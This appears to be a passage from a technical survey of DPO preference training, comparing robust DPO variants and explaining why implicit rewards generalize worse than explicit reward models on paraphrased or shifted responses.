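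Wasserstein DPO allows for examples that are close to the training data but not in it. It adds a training penalty on how sharply the loss changes when an example changes slightly. The method's usefulness depends on how closeness is measured, since two prompts that are close by that measure may not seem similar to a person.

Both versions have weaker guarantees than ordinary DPO. In the bounds that Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved, halving the error in the learned parameters takes four times as much data for DPO but sixteen times as much for the robust versions. They don't know whether a better analysis would remove this difference. The proofs also assume that the data cover every direction in the model's feature space, for every distribution within the radius.

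Kim and colleagues object that both versions allow prompts, responses and judgements to shift together. Training may then concentrate on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur and give too little weight to more typical ones. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the judgements. If the estimated chance that a response wins is $q$, DPO-PRO moves $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in the direction that increases the loss. This discourages overconfidence about close comparisons, but by design it does not address unfamiliar prompts.

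*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead treats three kinds of shift separately, each with its own radius. It gives more weight to the groups of examples with the highest loss, makes small changes to each prompt's numerical representation, and allows for a fraction of the labels being wrong. This allowance also stops the margin from growing without limit, as the softer labels in DP3O do. The method keeps the responses fixed, so it isn't designed to deal with unseen responses.

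### How well the robust methods work

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues first tested shifts in judgement. They trained small GPT-2 models on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test to favour anger. DPO did best when the test matched the training preferences, but its scores fell sharply as the two diverged, while those of both robust versions stayed stable. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on preferences based on two qualities scored by a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five measures in the test, including three that were not used in training.

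They also trained larger models on general preference data and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KL DPO scored 72% to 75% on IFEval, depending on $\tau$, while DPO scored 62%. On hard mathematics problems, KL DPO scored 22% to 24% and DPO scored 3%. However, KL DPO scored 8 to 10 points lower than DPO on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning.

The large gains may be due in large part to a weak DPO baseline. Jian and Yang used ordinary DPO to train the same Llama model on pairs of its own responses, scored by the same reward model. The trained model scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard mathematics, close to the KL DPO results. In their experiments, TPO raised the IFEval score to 79.6% at its best setting and changed scores on the other five benchmarks by less than 1.5 points.

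Jian and Yang also built a test that shifts groups, prompts and judgements separately, and measured how often each model ranked two responses correctly. The table shows the averages for ordinary and Wasserstein DPO.

| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Wasserstein | Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Different mix of groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
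| Reworded prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Different judgements | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three shifts | 82.6 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

Wasserstein DPO helped Qwen under every shift but never improved on DPO for Llama. TPO had the highest average accuracy for both models under every shift. For Qwen, it reached 85.5% on reworded prompts and 85.3% with all three shifts combined.

The rewording replaced words with synonyms, which is a much smaller change than going from Reddit posts to news. Ordinary DPO lost less than 4 points on Qwen and about 1 on Llama, so the robust methods had little to correct. How well the models rank responses to slightly altered prompts is also only indirect evidence of how well they would write in a new domain.

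## Tests of how well DPO models rank unfamiliar responses

A DPO model can both write and judge responses, because its implicit reward gives any response a score. To test its judgement, researchers take preference pairs that the model never trained on and count how often the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would get 50%. The test is easy to run because the model doesn't have to write anything and the recorded preferences serve as the correct answers.

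These tests usually compare the DPO model with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Both start from the same language model and minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model has an extra layer that computes a score from the network's hidden representation of the whole prompt and response, whereas the DPO model's score comes from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

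A DPO model's implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, not how likely the response is. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −60 and a rejected one −45, and DPO moves them to −58 and −44.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.05, so the model ranks the pair correctly even though it is still about 730,000 times as likely to write the rejected response. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, also uses implicit rewards to score DPO models.

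### Accuracy on other datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations judged by users. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, which included Reddit summaries and answers researched on the web. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the three models.

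| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

On familiar data, DPO's implicit reward and explicit reward models were about equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Both lost much more accuracy than that when moved to other data, about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit model.

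These three settings change the prompts, responses and judges together. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled HH-RLHF, so a model trained on one will get some pairs in the other "wrong" only because the judges disagree.

Two further settings, which used only Gemma-2B, come closer to separating response shift from prompt shift. To change the responses, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B, some written before iterative DPO and some after. GPT-4 labelled these responses. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The explicit model was more accurate under both shifts, though Lin and colleagues published these results only as a plot. The second setting also changes the responses somewhat, because summaries of news articles read differently from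 summaries of Reddit posts.

There were exceptions when Gemma-2B was trained on Arena. Its implicit reward did about a point better than the explicit model on two chat datasets and averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 or 7 points.

### Why the exact words matter

It is odd that such similar models should generalize differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward responds to a training step. If the hidden representations stay fixed, a small step on one pair changes an explicit model's score for any other response $y$ by

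$$\Delta r(y) = a\,\langle h_y,\; h_c - h_r\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt with its response and $a$ is positive. A response gains if the model represents it more like the chosen response than like the rejected one. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain too, even if it shares no words with it.

The implicit reward depends on the tokens themselves. Suppose a model can answer "sure", "certainly" or "no", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a training pair prefers "sure" to "no". A small training step raises the logit of "sure" by $d$, lowers that of "no" by $d$ and leaves that of "certainly" unchanged. The log-probability of "certainly" then falls by about $0.4d$, because "sure" has taken some of its probability. Its implicit reward therefore falls, even though it means almost the same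 as "sure". In longer responses, the change in a new response's reward depends on how each of its tokens relates to each token in the training pair. Matching tokens have the same kind of effect as in an explicit reward model, but different tokens that could replace each other tend to have the opposite effect.

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about responses made of tokens that do not appear in the training data. It assumes fixed hidden representations, one-token responses, and training data that both implicit and explicit reward models can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, however long training lasts. Training does not change the logits of those tokens, so their log-probabilities rise or fall by the same amount and every comparison between them stays a tie. An explicit reward model can rank the same pairs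 correctly if its hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a small experiment that did not assume fixed representations, Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, on new prompts as well as the training prompts. On paraphrases of these responses, such as "My response would be absolutely", the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were about 2% accurate.

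A score near zero is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the model's ranking of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. But the test repeated the same two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases across all the prompts, so reversing the ranking of a few phrases was enough to produce that score.

A more realistic experiment used six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The table shows ranking accuracy averaged over the models.

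| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but they lost more accuracy when the responses changed, 8.7 points on average against 4.4 for the implicit rewards. The implicit rewards were already much less accurate on the original pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial gap to the same cause, since even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses.

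The result was clearer for models trained on RewardMATH, a set of paired solutions to mathematics problems. They ranked about 97% of its held-out pairs correctly with either kind of reward. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have similar content in different wording, accuracy was 98.8% with explicit rewards and 51.5% with implicit rewards.

On new subjects, the implicit reward often did as well as the explicit model or better. On code, it scored about 8 points higher after training on UltraFeedback and 14 points higher after RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for this, and the advantage is not consistent across studies. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, while the implicit reward scored 71.7%. They used roughly 100,000 training pairs and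 tuned the settings separately for each method, which could also be why they found little difference on familiar data.

### New prompts with familiar responses

The implicit reward generalizes to new prompts when the possible responses are the same as in training. Im and Li (2024) proved this in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* for one-token responses such as "yes" and "no". In their setting, a model learns a persona by answering whether it would say various statements. A model learning a risk-averse persona, for example, should answer "yes" to a statement that prefers safe investments and "no" to one that expresses a fondness for large bets.

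If the hidden representations are fixed, each training pair changes the margin on a new prompt in proportion to the product of two factors. The first is the similarity between the representations of the two prompts. The second is 2 if both prompts have the same chosen and rejected responses, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if the prompts have no responses in common. For example, training statements that called for "yes" increase the margin in favour of "yes" on a new statement about safe investments, because the new statement resembles them. Razin and colleagues' theorem predicts failure when the second factor is 0. In this simplified setting, a model trained with DPO learns when to say "yes", but does not learn that "certainly" would be an equally good response.

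The proof assumes that statements form tight clusters around separate concepts and that new prompts come from the same clusters. It therefore doesn't cover unfamiliar prompts from another domain, and Im and Li themselves warn that similarity to the training prompts may mean little there. With $K$ concepts and $Q$ training examples in each cluster, their simplified bound on the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is

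$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

Even with one concept, this bound falls below 100% only when $Q$ exceeds five billion. The paper's appendix has a tighter bound, but the theorem is more useful for showing that more examples per concept and less overlap between concepts help.

Im and Li also trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1 to 16 personas. Margins on new statements grew during training, but grew more slowly with more personas.

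### Accurate ranking without good writing

Razin and colleagues proved that a DPO model can learn to judge responses well without learning to write good ones, even though it uses the same probabilities for both. Their proof counts against the idea that the implicit reward is weak because the model also has to learn to write, which is the harder task according to Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. For the implicit reward to score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct responses doesn't have to grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is about 148, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could judge perfectly and still have a chance of only about one in seven million.

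One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. After DPO training on 1,000 pairs, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The same DPO model produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each network.

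So the difficulty of writing doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank less accurately. It may still explain why models trained with DPO write worse than those trained with RLHF, which is the question Swamy and colleagues were trying to answer.

Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to whether more training or more data will improve a model's writing. Accuracy can rise while both responses in a pair lose probability, as in likelihood displacement. Tang and colleagues' online policies wrote better than offline ones despite ranking the original pairs less accurately. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy kept rising after DPO's win rate began to fall. They also varied the amount of training data and found that, on HH-RLHF, accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate kept improving well beyond that.

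### DPO models that label their own pairs

Ranking accuracy matters most when a developer uses the DPO model as a labeller. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could label its own responses to prompts that have no human judgements. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) was an early attempt to do this. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes how a developer scores each response by comparing its probability before and after DPO, then labels the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred. This removes the need for a separate reward model. But the new responses may be worded differently from the original pairs, and the score, known as the implicit reward, tends to be weak on such responses.

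Lin and colleagues measured how much a weaker labeller reduces the gains from iterative DPO. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds of DPO on a different set of prompts. In each round, either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward scored eight responses per prompt, and the best and worst became the new preference pair. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both runs used fresh responses, so most of the improvement in this experiment depended on which reward labelled them. The preference-distillation study with Pythia likewise found that an explicit reward model ranked newly generated responses more accurately.

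Choosing the best of several responses is harder than ranking two. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then reworded the prompt so that only one style suited it. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the right response 39.3% of the time and the project's DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both models have the same 8-billion-parameter base, but they may have trained on different preference pairs, which could account for some of the gap.

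The best evidence for self-labelling comes from Ultra-DPO, which scores the policy's fresh responses with the implicit reward. On HH-RLHF, its win rate against the SFT model was about 6 points higher than that of online DPO with a separate reward model as judge. But Ultra-DPO also trains on the original human judgements at every step, while online DPO relied on the reward model's labels, so the result doesn't show that the implicit reward is the better judge. The human judgements may limit the damage from wrong scores, but He and colleagues don't expect self-labelling to make up for human data that are too sparse or unrepresentative.
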